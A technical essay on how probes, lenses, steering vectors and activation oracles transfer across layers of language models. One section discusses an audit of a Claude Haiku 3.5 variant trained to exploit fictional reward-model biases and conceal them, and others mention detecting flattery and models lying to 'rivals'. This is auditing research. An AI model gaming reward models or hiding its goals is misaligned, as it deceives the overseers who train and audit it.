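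A layer's effect near a typical activation can be approximated by a matrix, which can be split into a stretch and a rotation. If the matrix is symmetric and all its stretching factors are positive, there is no rotation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) finds that real layers depart from symmetry about as much as an arbitrary matrix does. In the model it studies, the coordinate directions used to compute concepts rotate rigidly from layer to layer, and nothing fixes their orientation. Their angle to the model's output direction stays constant as they rotate, so tracking only that angle would not reveal the rotation.

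*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) is the broadest measurement of how far concepts rotate across layers, covering 17 concepts in 29 base models. For each concept, Henry paired sentences that express it with sentences that don't, averaged the activations of each group at every layer, and took the difference between the two averages. He then divided the layers into regions, each around a depth where the two groups are especially well separated. There were about 2.2 regions per concept, so an average region spans a little under half the model.

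The concept's direction at the start of the dominant region had an average cosine of 0.285 with its direction at the end, an angle of about 73°. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model, and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Errors in estimating the direction can't explain this, since Henry puts the cosine they alone would produce at 0.970.

Under the worked example's assumptions, a cosine of 0.285 would reduce accuracy from 97.7% to 72%. The loss over a single layer is much smaller. For regions that ended before the last layer, the direction at the end had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later, which would reduce accuracy only to 95%.

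Henry's figures could misstate the rotation in two ways. First, he takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a complete reversal of direction would count as no rotation, even though it would make a frozen probe wrong almost every time. Second, each region starts where the sentences are hardest to separate, so the direction there may partly reflect other differences between the sentences. The low cosine would then come from comparing two different features rather than from one feature rotating.

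Steering directions also rotate between layers, so *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) had to remove shared components from its steering vectors separately at every layer.

These rotations are compatible with *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), which finds that only the first and last layers turn activations by large angles, close to 90°, and that the middle layers turn them little. The difference between two class means can turn far even when the means themselves barely turn. Suppose two classes have means (100, 1, 0) and (100, −1, 0) at one layer, and (100, 0, 1) and (100, 0, −1) at the next. Each mean has turned by less than 1°, but the difference between them has turned by 90°. So high similarity between two layers' activations is poor evidence that a probe will transfer between them.

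The size and direction of a layer's updates may help explain why transfer is often better late in a model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's update with the residual stream it adds to in Llama 3.1 70B. Updates became much smaller relative to the stream around the middle of the model and grew again only in the last few layers. In much of the first half, updates tended to point against the stream, which suggests that the layers were erasing features. From the middle onward, they pointed along the stream and strengthened features already present.

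If an update only scales up the existing activation by a constant factor, a linear probe still ranks examples the same way, though the scaling affects its threshold. But a probe trained on an early layer may depend on features that later layers erase. This account is plausible but incomplete, because Csordás and colleagues measured whole activations on ten maths problems. A feature can change completely with almost no effect on the whole vector, as the class-mean example shows.

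### Why a low cosine doesn't prove that a probe will fail

A cosine of 0.285 would be damaging if the class difference D kept its length as it rotated. But layers in a residual stream often add a new component while leaving the old one in place. Suppose D changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2). It has turned by 45°, but its component along the probe direction w = (1, 0) is still 2, so the probe is still 97.7% accurate. If D became (2, 6.7), its cosine with the old direction would be 0.285, and the frozen probe would still be just as accurate. A refitted probe would do better because it could also use the new component.

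In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos tested frozen probes for harmful requests on models whose directions had rotated. He took probes from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied each to two successors of its base model: one fine-tuned on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and one tuned to follow instructions. This compares different models at the same layer, so it doesn't measure transfer between layers, but it does show how well a rotation predicts the loss in probe performance.

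The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°. On the XSTest benchmark, the probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The angle didn't predict the change in AUROC. The largest drop came with one of the largest rotations, but other rotations of over 30° came with no loss.

Part of the reason is that when AUROC is near the top of its range, a moderate loss of separation between the classes lowers it only slightly. In the Gaussian model, that separation, in units of the classes' standard deviation, is √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC). If a refitted probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and a 34° rotation leaves a frozen probe with 83% of the separation, the frozen probe's AUROC is still 0.91. With 28.5% of the separation, as after a rotation of about 73°, it would be 0.68. The rotations between Tsatsos's models are mild compared with those Henry reports between layers, so Tsatsos's results are no reason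 to expect transfer across a 73° rotation.

For the reasoning models, his probes also kept more separation than the cosines implied (88–98% rather than 82–86%). Some of the rotation was probably into directions that the probes gave little weight, as in the change from (2, 0) to (2, 2). The evidence for this is thin, with only four model families, and the instruction-tuned models didn't show the same pattern.

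The cosine also depends on the units of the coordinates. Before computing it, Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its reasoning successor, this gave a stable cosine of about 0.82. Without this step, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts, because a few very large coordinates dominated it. Averaging over the last eight tokens may have contributed to this problem, since in a very short prompt they include the first token, where the largest values usually occur.

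A high cosine doesn't guarantee transfer either. In the examples with a shifted average, a tripled scale and a noisier second axis, the class difference doesn't rotate, yet accuracy falls to between 50% and 69%. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports a similar gap between cosine and transfer for steering vectors extracted with one prompt template and used with another. After accounting for the task, the cosine between the two templates' vectors explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred.

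### Finding the cause by trying repairs in order

If a frozen readout fails, one can find out why by applying increasingly flexible repairs until its performance recovers. Every prompt produces an activation at both layers, so most of these repairs need no labels. The table lists them for a linear probe on a model with 4,096 numbers per token:

| Repair | What it adjusts | Numbers to fit | Labels needed? | Likely cause if it works |
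|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recentre | Average activation | 4,096 | No | Shifted average |
| Rescale | Overall length, then the spread of each coordinate | 1, then 4,096 | No | Growth with depth, or outlier dimensions |
| Reset the threshold | The constant b | 1 | Yes, or a target alarm rate | An offset that the averages don't capture |
| Fit an orthogonal map | Directions, but not lengths or angles | About 8.4 million | No | Rotation of the whole activation |
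| Fit an affine map | Any linear change, plus a shift | About 16.8 million | No | Uneven stretching or mixing of directions |
| Refit the probe | w and b | 4,097 | Yes | Different cues for the same property |

Recentring subtracts the test layer's average activation and adds the training layer's. For a linear probe, this only adds a constant to every score, so it can restore accuracy but not AUROC. If AUROC has fallen too, the simplest repair that could help is to rescale each coordinate separately.

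Recentring also repairs the example where everything triples. It moves the class means from 3 and 9 to −1 and 5, with the threshold of 2 exactly halfway between them. Because recentring fixes both growth and a shift, telling them apart requires testing rescaling on its own too. Dividing by 3 fixes the tripled activations, but rescaling the shifted ones by any positive factor doesn't work because nearly all their scores stay above zero.

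Rescaling each coordinate fixes the noisy second axis by shrinking its standard deviation from 20 back to 0.5. It is also best to rescale before fitting any larger map, because such maps minimise squared error and a coordinate with values in the thousands would otherwise dominate the fit.

The threshold may still be wrong after recentring and rescaling, for example if one class has a long tail that pulls the average away from the midpoint. The examples used to reset the threshold should resemble the inputs the probe will be used on. When Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, even on the same model and layer.

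An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them. Let X and Y be tables of centred activations for the same tokens at the test layer and the training layer, with one row per token. The best map is the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖². If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then

Q = UVᵀ

An orthogonal map can undo the 60° rotation in the worked example if the whole activation rotates together, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes for concept directions. If one concept's direction moves relative to everything else, no orthogonal map can realign it without misaligning the rest.

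An affine map can also stretch directions by different amounts and mix them. Applying a linear probe with weights w after an affine map with matrix A is equivalent to applying a linear probe with weights Aᵀw directly to the test layer, so refitting a probe there should do at least as well, given enough data. If refitting works but the affine map doesn't, the label is easy to predict from the test layer but the old probe's score isn't. The two probes then probably rely on different cues, such as the topic of a task at one layer and the model's preference for it at another.

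Larger maps can also make the corrections that smaller ones make, so only the smallest map that works is informative about the cause. If an affine map restores a probe but nobody tried recentring, the result is little evidence of rotation. Several causes can also act together, and performance then recovers in steps, so it helps to report the score after every repair. It's best to fit the repairs on one set of prompts and test them on another, because a map with millions of parameters can easily overfit.

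Nadaf's study gives a rough measure of how much simple repairs help the logit lens. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from three families, he fitted a separate shift and scale for every coordinate to make each layer's activations resemble the last layer's. This reduced the squared error by an average of 24.9% in Mistral, 10.8% in Llama and 2.8% in Gemma-2.

So something else accounted for most of the difference between the layers. Nadaf takes the low figure for Gemma-2 to mean that its layers already use nearly the same coordinates as the final layer. It could equally mean that they differ from the final layer by a rotation, which adjusting each coordinate separately can't correct, or that later layers add content that no map could predict.

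A closer fit didn't make the answers easier to read either. Layers that needed larger corrections tended to lose more readability afterwards (r = −0.478). Nadaf argues that squared error rewards matching the directions with the most variance, and that these have little to do with the answer to a particular question. A repair should therefore be judged by the readout's score, not by how closely the repaired activations match those of the training layer.

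He also tried increasingly flexible decoders on 12 tasks in six models, for 72 combinations. The logit lens found the answer in 61 of them. Adjusting each coordinate added one more, and a small neural network trained on the activations added another five. None of the decoders worked in the remaining five.

Nadaf concludes that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly in the five cases where only the neural network worked, but he did not test the orthogonal map, the full affine map or the refitted linear probe, any of which might have been enough. His results show why a refitted decoder needs a control. On a task about the colours of objects, the neural network had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. An identical network trained on shuffled answers reached 88–99% by learning which colours are common.

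## Do different layers hold different information, and does the model use what a readout finds?

Different layers can hold different information at the same token, so a readout may fail on a new layer even after refitting. Even when a readout works, the model may not be using the information it recovers. In Gemma-3-27B, probes still predict the model's preferences at layers where replacing the same activation no longer changes its choices. Conversely, adding a vector at an early layer can make a model answer correctly even when a vocabulary lens detects no trace of the answer.

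### Why refitting can fail

The activations at one layer, taken over all tokens, fully determine the activations at the next. Information about a property Y therefore can't increase with depth:

I(Y; H(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(l))

H(l) is the set of activations for every token at layer l, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a probe detects a property at layer 20, the prompt and every earlier layer also contained the necessary information somewhere. *some additional sae thoughts*, a LessWrong post, makes this point and adds that later layers can still make particular properties easier for a linear probe to find.

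But most probes read a single token, and there the information can rise as well as fall. Suppose that each prompt begins and ends with either "cat" or "dog", in all four combinations equally often, and we want to know from the last token whether the two words match. The table shows how accurate a refitted probe would be at five successive stages of an invented model:

| Stage | What the last token's activation holds | Logistic regression | Non-linear probe |
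|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The last word | 50% | 50% |
| Attention copies the first word | Both words | 50% | 100% |
| A feed-forward block compares them | Both words and the result | 100% | 100% |
| A later layer erases the result | Both words | 50% | 100% |
| A later layer erases the first word | The last word | 50% | 50% |

Let a stand for the first word and b for the last, each 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". The words match when a·b = 1, and logistic regression on a and b finds no direction that helps. The feed-forward block can solve this by computing

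c = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(−a − b − 1)

which is 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. A linear probe can then read the answer from c, although the block has added no information that the activation didn't already hold.

When logistic regression fails in this example, the last token may lack the first word, or it may hold both words but not the result of comparing them. A non-linear probe can tell these cases apart. But its success right after the attention step doesn't show that the model has compared the words, because the probe makes the comparison itself. Even at the last stage, where both probes fail, the first token still holds the information.

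### A concept that appeared only at the earlier layer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a large difference between layers when they audited an altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score a language model's answers during training). They then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. One of the biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.

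The audit's main goal was to discover that the model represented its odd habits as ways of exploiting errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder just before the model's midpoint. They report that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had located a feature for reward-model bias there. They tried the autoencoder on nine prompts, from a question about hidden goals to a request for an omelette recipe. As training went on, its descriptions generally mentioned reward models more often, and some named the fictional study.

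Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model didn't reveal the reward-model concept, though they often identified individual biases. Each autoencoder was trained and used on the same layer, so this isn't a failure of frozen transfer. One plausible explanation is that the model uses a general idea of what reward models score highly to select a behaviour, and only the behaviour is needed in later layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues, using a different method, didn't find reward-model features at later layers either.

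The later layer may still hold the concept, though. A verbalizer trained for reconstruction can omit a concept that accounts for very little of the activation's variance with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

Results at the earlier layer also show that the type of decoder matters. A sparse autoencoder trained there found features for individual biases but not for the general concept, even though the verbalizer's output mentioned it. Both had trained only on generic text, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information about the fictional study.

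A useful further test would be to train a linear probe at each layer to recognise answers that exploit some of the biases, then test it on answers that exploit the others. A probe that had only learned to detect mentions of chocolate would fail.

Two-thirds depth is a common default. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it for their main quantitative evaluations, and kitft's public autoencoders read from about the same depth. An auditor who relied on that default for the altered Haiku model might have found the symptoms but missed their common cause. This example covers only one concept in one model, so it doesn't show that earlier layers are generally better for audits.

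### Probing what each layer adds

We can't tell from an ordinary probe at layer 20 whether layer 20 or layer 5 computed a property, because what layer 5 wrote is often still in the residual stream. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes on each layer's update alone, h(l+1) − h(l).

Their prompts were short sequences that followed abstract patterns. The pattern ABBA, for example, could appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. They trained probes to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested them on the other. Since the vocabularies had no words in common, a probe couldn't succeed by recognising particular words. They trained other probes to identify a visible word.

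The pattern was easiest to read from the middle layers' updates, and the word's identity became harder to read over the same range. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about individual words into information about how the words relate. A probe placed before those layers may fail however much data it is trained on, because the model hasn't yet made the pattern linearly readable at that token.

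A probe can read a property from a layer's update even if the layer didn't compute it. Attention may have copied the result from another token, or the layer may have strengthened or even erased something already present. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 for one pattern and −1 for another, and a layer removes that component. The update is then −1 for the first pattern and 1 for the second, so a probe on the update would be perfectly accurate even though the layer erased the information. Zhang and colleagues found that updates in the middle layers were more often at right angles or opposed to the residual stream than those in outer layers, so some middle-layer updates may erase information.

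To find which layers produced the information a probe uses, one can take an ordinary probe at a later layer and split its score into the contributions of earlier layers. The difference between the two classes' average contributions from a layer shows how much that layer widened the gap between the classes at the probe's layer, or narrowed it if the difference is negative. If the total gap is 4 and layer 12 contributes 3, then layer 12 produced most of the gap. This method follows only the probe's direction, so an earlier layer that encoded the property in another direction could contribute zero even though later layers depended on that encoding.

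Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a model depends on its middle layers. They used an information-based score to identify attention heads that combine information, and in the Qwen3 model they mapped, most of these heads were in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B-IT, disabling the heads that combine information reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads did, and disabling heads that mainly preserve information reduced it least. The heads that combine information therefore matter for reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the pattern information that the probes found.

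### Where preferences are readable and where they affect choices

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Gilg and colleagues did this in two ways for the task preferences of Gemma-3-27B. The tests worked at different layers, partly because they involved different tokens:

| Test | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading preference with a linear probe | End-of-turn token | Best at 32, and still readable at 59 |
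| Steering with the preference vector | Tokens of the two tasks | Mainly 17–26, strongest at 23 |
| Patching from another prompt | End-of-turn token | 28–34 |

In the steering test, Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks, added the preference vector to the tokens of one and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23, with a vector only 6% as long as the average activation, the model picked the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

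For the patching test, they ran the same two tasks in the opposite order, saved the activation at the end-of-turn token, and pasted it into the original run at the same token. If that activation stores the choice, the model should switch its choice. Patching any single layer up to layer 24 almost never changed the choice. Patching any single layer from 28 to 34 changed more than half of the choices, and patching layer 35 changed almost none.

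These windows suggest that the model evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, that attention then carries the result to the end-of-turn token, and that later computation reads it from there. Steering peaked at layer 23 and decoding at layer 32, but they were done at different tokens, so the gap is weak evidence that readable information goes unused.

The comparison between probing and patching is stronger because both concern the end-of-turn token. A probe can still read preference there long after layer 35, but a patch no longer affects the choice. An activation at this token can influence the answer only if attention in a later layer carries its content to a later token. After that, changing the original activation has no effect, but the information can remain there. A probe at layer 50 can therefore read a choice that the model has already made.

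The patched activation carried more than one kind of information. When Gilg and colleagues replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the share of choices that flipped fell from about 84% to 31%. The remaining flips can't depend on what the tasks were, so they probably come from information about which position to pick. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 reduced the share only to about 75%.

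A direction that can control a choice may not be necessary for it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from every token, the model made the same choice in 98–99% of cases, even when they removed it at layer 23. They suggest that enough other directions contribute to the choice that removing this one rarely changes it.

Surprisingly, removing a random direction changed more choices, with agreement falling to 75–96%. This may be because a random direction picks up part of any very large coordinate. In 5,376 dimensions, a coordinate of 10,000 would put about 136 units along a typical random direction, whereas a trained probe may give that coordinate almost no weight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rare activations of unusual length in this model, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

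### Good decoding without steering in Qwen-3.5-122B

Gilg and colleagues could read preferences better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, but could barely steer them. The probe reached r = 0.946 at layer 38, compared with 0.874 at the layer they steered in Gemma. Reversing the steering vector's sign changed the share of choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. This change stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 when they made the vector up to 40 times longer than in the initial test.

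This pilot used only 10 pairs of tasks, so the estimates are very rough. Gilg and colleagues note that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, and that steering along a single direction tends to have a weaker effect in such models.

The Qwen experiments may also have missed the right layers. They tested six, at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90% of the model's depth. In Gemma, steering worked mainly between 27% and 42%, which is between the first two depths tested in Qwen. Testing Qwen's layers in that range would help show whether it uses the direction.

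### Readable too early, or everywhere

A property can also be readable many layers before it affects the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a model represents the expertise it infers in a conversation partner. A probe read this best at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect on behaviour. The same activation difference began to affect behaviour only near layer 36, where probes found little signal. A control condition showed no such delay. The paper suggests that the delay grows the more the model has to infer the attribute instead of being told it. Researchers could test this by stating the partner's expertise more or less explicitly.

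A probe that works at every layer doesn't show where the model uses a property. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on the full activation of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, scored 100% at all 32 layers, although the causal effect was concentrated at layer 5. A probe limited to one direction was more selective but still worked over roughly the first half of the model.

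A model may use only part of what a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the direction of a truth probe at layer 20, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. It then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the features responsible. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed behaviour on only 6.8% of statements. Removing another set of 16, which were aligned with the probe and also strongly influenced the output, changed behaviour on 12.1%. The features most closely aligned with a probe are therefore not always the ones that affect behaviour most.

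### Function vectors that a lens can't read

Nadaf studied the reverse case, in which a vector changes a model's behaviour although a lens can't read the answer. A function vector represents a task, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. He computed it at a given layer as

v = average h with demonstrations − average h without demonstrations

where h is the activation at the last token and each average covers 15 inputs. He then added the vector, multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 5, to a prompt without demonstrations and checked whether the model performed the task.

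For each of the study's 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf took the steering accuracy at the best layer and strength, and the logit lens's accuracy at its own best layer. A logit lens readout counted as correct if the right answer was among its top ten tokens. Nadaf considered either method successful if its accuracy was above 10%.

He had expected to find cases where the lens could read the answer but steering failed, but he found only three, all in Mistral models. In 10 combinations, steering worked but the lens failed. Steering was most effective at layers 2 to 8, while the lens could read answers only at layers 28 to 32.

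This makes sense if a function vector encodes which task to perform rather than the answer. A vector that makes the model name a capital needn't resemble "Paris", because the model can work out the answer later. When Nadaf passed the vectors themselves through the unembedding, the resulting tokens formed no coherent set, even for vectors with a steering accuracy above 90%. The vectors worked best on tasks a model could already do without demonstrations (r = 0.72 to 0.87 across models), so they seem to trigger existing abilities.

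However, the 10 cases are weaker evidence that models use unreadable information, because Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the vector, when the model may not have been performing the task. After he added the vector in Mistral models, the lens's accuracy rose by as much as 0.91. In Llama and Gemma, its accuracy barely changed on the tasks it couldn't read, although steering worked there too.

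Differences in scoring may explain some of these cases. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next three to five tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. A model that continued with "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test and might fail the lens test. Applying the lens at each generated token would show how often this happened.

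A vector that steers a model at one layer can also be the wrong direction to probe for at another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained one steering vector at a time at different layers of reasoning models. Many layers gave similar performance, but the changes caused by an early vector spread out as they passed through the model and became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. So a probe built from one layer's vector might find nothing at another layer, even when steering works equally well at both.

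### Are steering and patching good tests of use?

A common objection is that steering shows what a model can be made to do rather than what it normally does. The added vector may produce an activation that no real prompt would, and the model may respond through a pathway it rarely uses. Nadaf cites earlier work that found such dormant pathways, separate from where the information appeared to be encoded.

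A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. The vector may be too weak, at the wrong token or at the wrong layer, or other directions may compensate for the change. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked whether its steering method worked at all by steering towards a different answer at the point where the model gives its answer. This changed none of 400 responses, so the paper drew no conclusion from its steering experiment, which seems right. Without that check, readers could easily have mistaken the failure to steer for evidence that the model ignores the information.

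The choice of layer may have mattered in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Their autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into an activation and inserted that into the model, but the rhyme didn't change. The same procedure consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an autoencoder trained at the layer that Lindsey and colleagues had linked to planning. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer.

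Patching avoids unnatural vectors by using an activation from a real prompt, but it replaces the whole activation at that token. Just before the model produces its answer, that activation has to contain whatever determines the next token. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* acknowledges that it would be surprising if swapping it didn't change the answer. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses one particular property.

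*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this ambiguity in vision transformers that count objects. Patching the object tokens at middle layers changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. Those tokens might carry the count in a form the probes can't read, or something else the model needs in order to count. At the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching them didn't change the predicted count.

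These problems are good reasons not to rely on a single intervention, but controls can deal with many of them. Adding a random vector of the same length tests whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. Swapping in an activation from another prompt with the same property should leave the behaviour unchanged. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, swapping in an activation from another mention of the same answer left that answer in place 98.2% of the time, and a random change of equal size altered it only 0.3% of the time. The effect of a swap therefore depended on which answer the activation represented.

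A failure to steer a model is also harder to interpret if the model never shows the target behaviour to begin with. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that answered rivals and allies differently. A probe identified the true answer perfectly, but steering with small vectors never made a reward-trained model answer rivals truthfully in 1,000 trials per condition. This model never answered them truthfully without steering either, so the experiment might have missed a weak effect. A version that had only been instructed to behave this way told rivals the truth about 20% of the time, and the rate stayed between 21.4% and 22.6% as steering strength increased eightfold. This makes the negative result more convincing, though only for the strengths tested.

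In Gemma-3-27B, patching at layer 34 flipped more than half of the choices, but patching at layer 35 flipped almost none. If patching worked only because replacing a whole activation disrupts the model, it should have worked about as well at both layers.

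## Can one readout be made to work at many layers?

A single readout can work at many layers, but researchers usually have to train it on those layers or convert the activations into a common form first. Readouts that take in several layers together have mostly done only slightly better than a readout at one well-chosen layer, and some have done worse. There are four main approaches:

| Approach | What the readout receives | Main cost |
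|---|---|---|
| Map each layer into a common form | One layer, after a learned map | A separate map for every layer |
| Train on pooled layers | One layer at a time, from any of those used in training | Lower accuracy at each layer if directions change |
| Read several layers at once | Several layers' activations for the same tokens | More parameters or longer inputs |
| Compare with reference examples | Distances to the activations of fixed examples | Reference activations to compute and store for each layer |

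A readout that takes several layers as input removes the need to choose one, but it doesn't solve the transfer problem because it needs all of those layers every time. The other approaches can, at least in principle, produce a readout that works on one layer at a time.

### Mapping layers into a common form

Suppose a researcher has a decoder for layer 20 and wants to use it at layer 10. She can run the model on unlabelled text, save both layers' activations for each token, and fit a matrix A and a vector b so that A·h(10) + b is close to h(20). She then applies the decoder to the mapped activation. The tuned lens's translators are similar, except that they learn to match the model's final prediction.

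Learning a map between layers is rarely worthwhile for a single linear probe, because refitting the probe at layer 10 needs far fewer parameters and should work at least as well. A map is more useful when labels are scarce, when it can serve many probes, or when the readout takes a lot of compute to train. The layer-20 verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B would be a good test case, since rescaling the activations barely changed its scores at other layers.

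A map from layer 10 to layer 20 has the same drawback as the tuned lens, since the decoder may output results that the model hasn't computed by layer 10. A map from layer 20 back to layer 10 can't recover information that the layers in between erased.

### Training one readout on pooled layers

Pooling treats activations from different layers as separate training examples for the same readout. The Gaussian model from the section on what changes between layers gives a rough idea of how much class separation a linear probe loses as a result. Suppose the class difference has the same length at two layers but points in directions that are an angle θ apart. Suppose also that the noise is equal in all directions and the researcher has centred each layer. A probe trained equally on both layers then points halfway between the two directions and keeps a share cos(θ/2) of the separation that each layer's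 own probe achieves, while a frozen probe, trained on one layer and applied unchanged to the other, keeps only cos(θ) at the second layer.

If each layer's own probe is 97.7% accurate, the results are:

| Angle between layers | Frozen probe at the other layer | Pooled probe at either layer |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 84% | 96% |
| 73° | 72% | 95% |
| 90° | 50% | 92% |
| 120° | 16% | 84% |
| 180° | 2% | 50% |

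Henry's average rotation within a region was about 73°, so pooling two layers whose directions differ by that much would reduce accuracy only a little. The loss grows with the number of different directions. For K layers with directions all at right angles, the share falls to 1/√K, and with ten such layers the pooled probe would be only 74% accurate. Pooling is therefore promising within a block of similar layers but much less so across a whole model.

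Larger readouts can adapt more because they can treat each layer differently. An activation oracle, for example, gets the layer number in its prompt. This may help explain why oracles trained at three depths also worked at the depths in between.

Researchers would measure how much pooling reduces performance in a real model by comparing a pooled probe with probes refitted at each layer, using the same labelled prompts. A thousand prompts at ten layers give 10,000 activations but only a thousand independent examples.

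### Activation oracles that read several layers

A standard activation oracle receives activations from one layer in each example, while a multi-layer oracle receives them from several layers for the same tokens. The multi-layer prompt has a placeholder for each combination of layer and token, so five layers and 20 tokens need 100 placeholders. The oracle can attend to whichever layer is most useful for the question, or combine information from several.

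Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, credit this idea to their co-author Niclas Luick. In his early experiments with Qwen3-4B, single-layer oracles averaged about 65% accuracy on yes-or-no tasks they hadn't trained on, three-layer oracles about 72%, and the best six-layer oracle 76.4%. Accuracy improved most on judging whether a text was in English and whether a sentence referred to one individual, rising from about 60% to between 80% and 90%. Scores on tasks from training hardly changed.

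Those two properties may be easiest to read at early layers. If so, a single-layer oracle trained at the right depth might do just as well, and the gain would come from including a good layer rather than from combining layers.

Bauer and colleagues later compared layers on AObench, a set of evaluations they built for activation oracles. Its tasks include finding a secret word that a model is avoiding, detecting flattery and predicting whether a model is about to revise its reasoning. A score of 0 means chance performance. Layer 22, 62% of the way through the model, was the best single layer and scored 0.025 higher than layer 18. An oracle that read layers 21 to 25 together had a gain of 0.05.

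It's unclear whether that 0.05 gain is measured from layer 18 or layer 22. If it's from layer 18, the better layer and the extra layers each account for half of it. If it's from layer 22, the extra layers helped twice as much as the better layer did. Bauer and colleagues say that choosing a layer at about 65% of depth is enough to get most of the gains, which fits better if the baseline is layer 18.

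The extra layers helped most with model diffing (finding differences between a fine-tuned model and the original). The extra layers and a new set of training questions together produced most of the improvement in how specific the oracle's answers were, from 0.076 to 0.205. All the training changes combined raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single step. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal, although they found the new oracles much easier to use. They warn that reading more layers makes the input longer and can slow training.

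Some of the gain may come from the number of activations rather than the variety of layers. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles hallucinate less when they receive activations from more tokens, and a five-layer oracle receives five times as many activations as a single-layer oracle for the same text. More activations could also make it easier for the oracle to reconstruct the text and answer from the reconstruction, a problem that AObench tries to control for. Giving a single-layer oracle five times as many tokens would be a useful comparison.

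### Multi-layer probes compared with single-layer probes

Probes are easier to compare fairly, because single-layer and multi-layer versions can train on the same labelled examples. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) makes this comparison for probes that detect false answers, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Its multi-layer method, LayerMix, fits a logistic regression at every layer, keeps the five with the best cross-validated AUROC, and averages their predicted probabilities.

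LayerMix had an average AUROC of 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer. Averaging the probes from all layers gave 0.944, and always using the middle layer gave 0.941. The best single layer had an unfair advantage because it was picked using the test results, whereas LayerMix chose its layers using the training data. The method is also fast, taking about 35 seconds to score every layer and train the probes for 5,000 examples.

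Averaging probes helps most when they make different mistakes. If K probes are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the variance of the error by

1/K + (1 − 1/K)·ρ

In the Gaussian model, averaging five probes whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would raise AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984. With a correlation of 0.97, it would rise only to 0.954, the AUROC that Lee and colleagues found. The five layers were usually next to one another (layers 17 to 21 in one case), so their probes probably made nearly the same mistakes. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because the other four probes were slightly worse than the best one.

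A more complex way of combining layers did worse on the same data. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) compress each layer's activation to 128 numbers and train a small transformer to read the layers as a sequence. On each model's most likely answers, this beat the better of two last-layer probes by 0.1 to 1.6 points of AUROC (out of 100) in five models. But the last layer is a weak baseline because it mostly encodes the next token. When Lee and colleagues ran the method on their data, it scored 0.928, below even the middle-layer probe.

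Lee and colleagues used prewritten true and false answers and limit their conclusions to that setting, so combining layers could still help elsewhere. Suresh and colleagues report significant gains over single-layer probes on prompts from outside the training domains, and Nordby and colleagues report that linear probes benefit from combining several layers.

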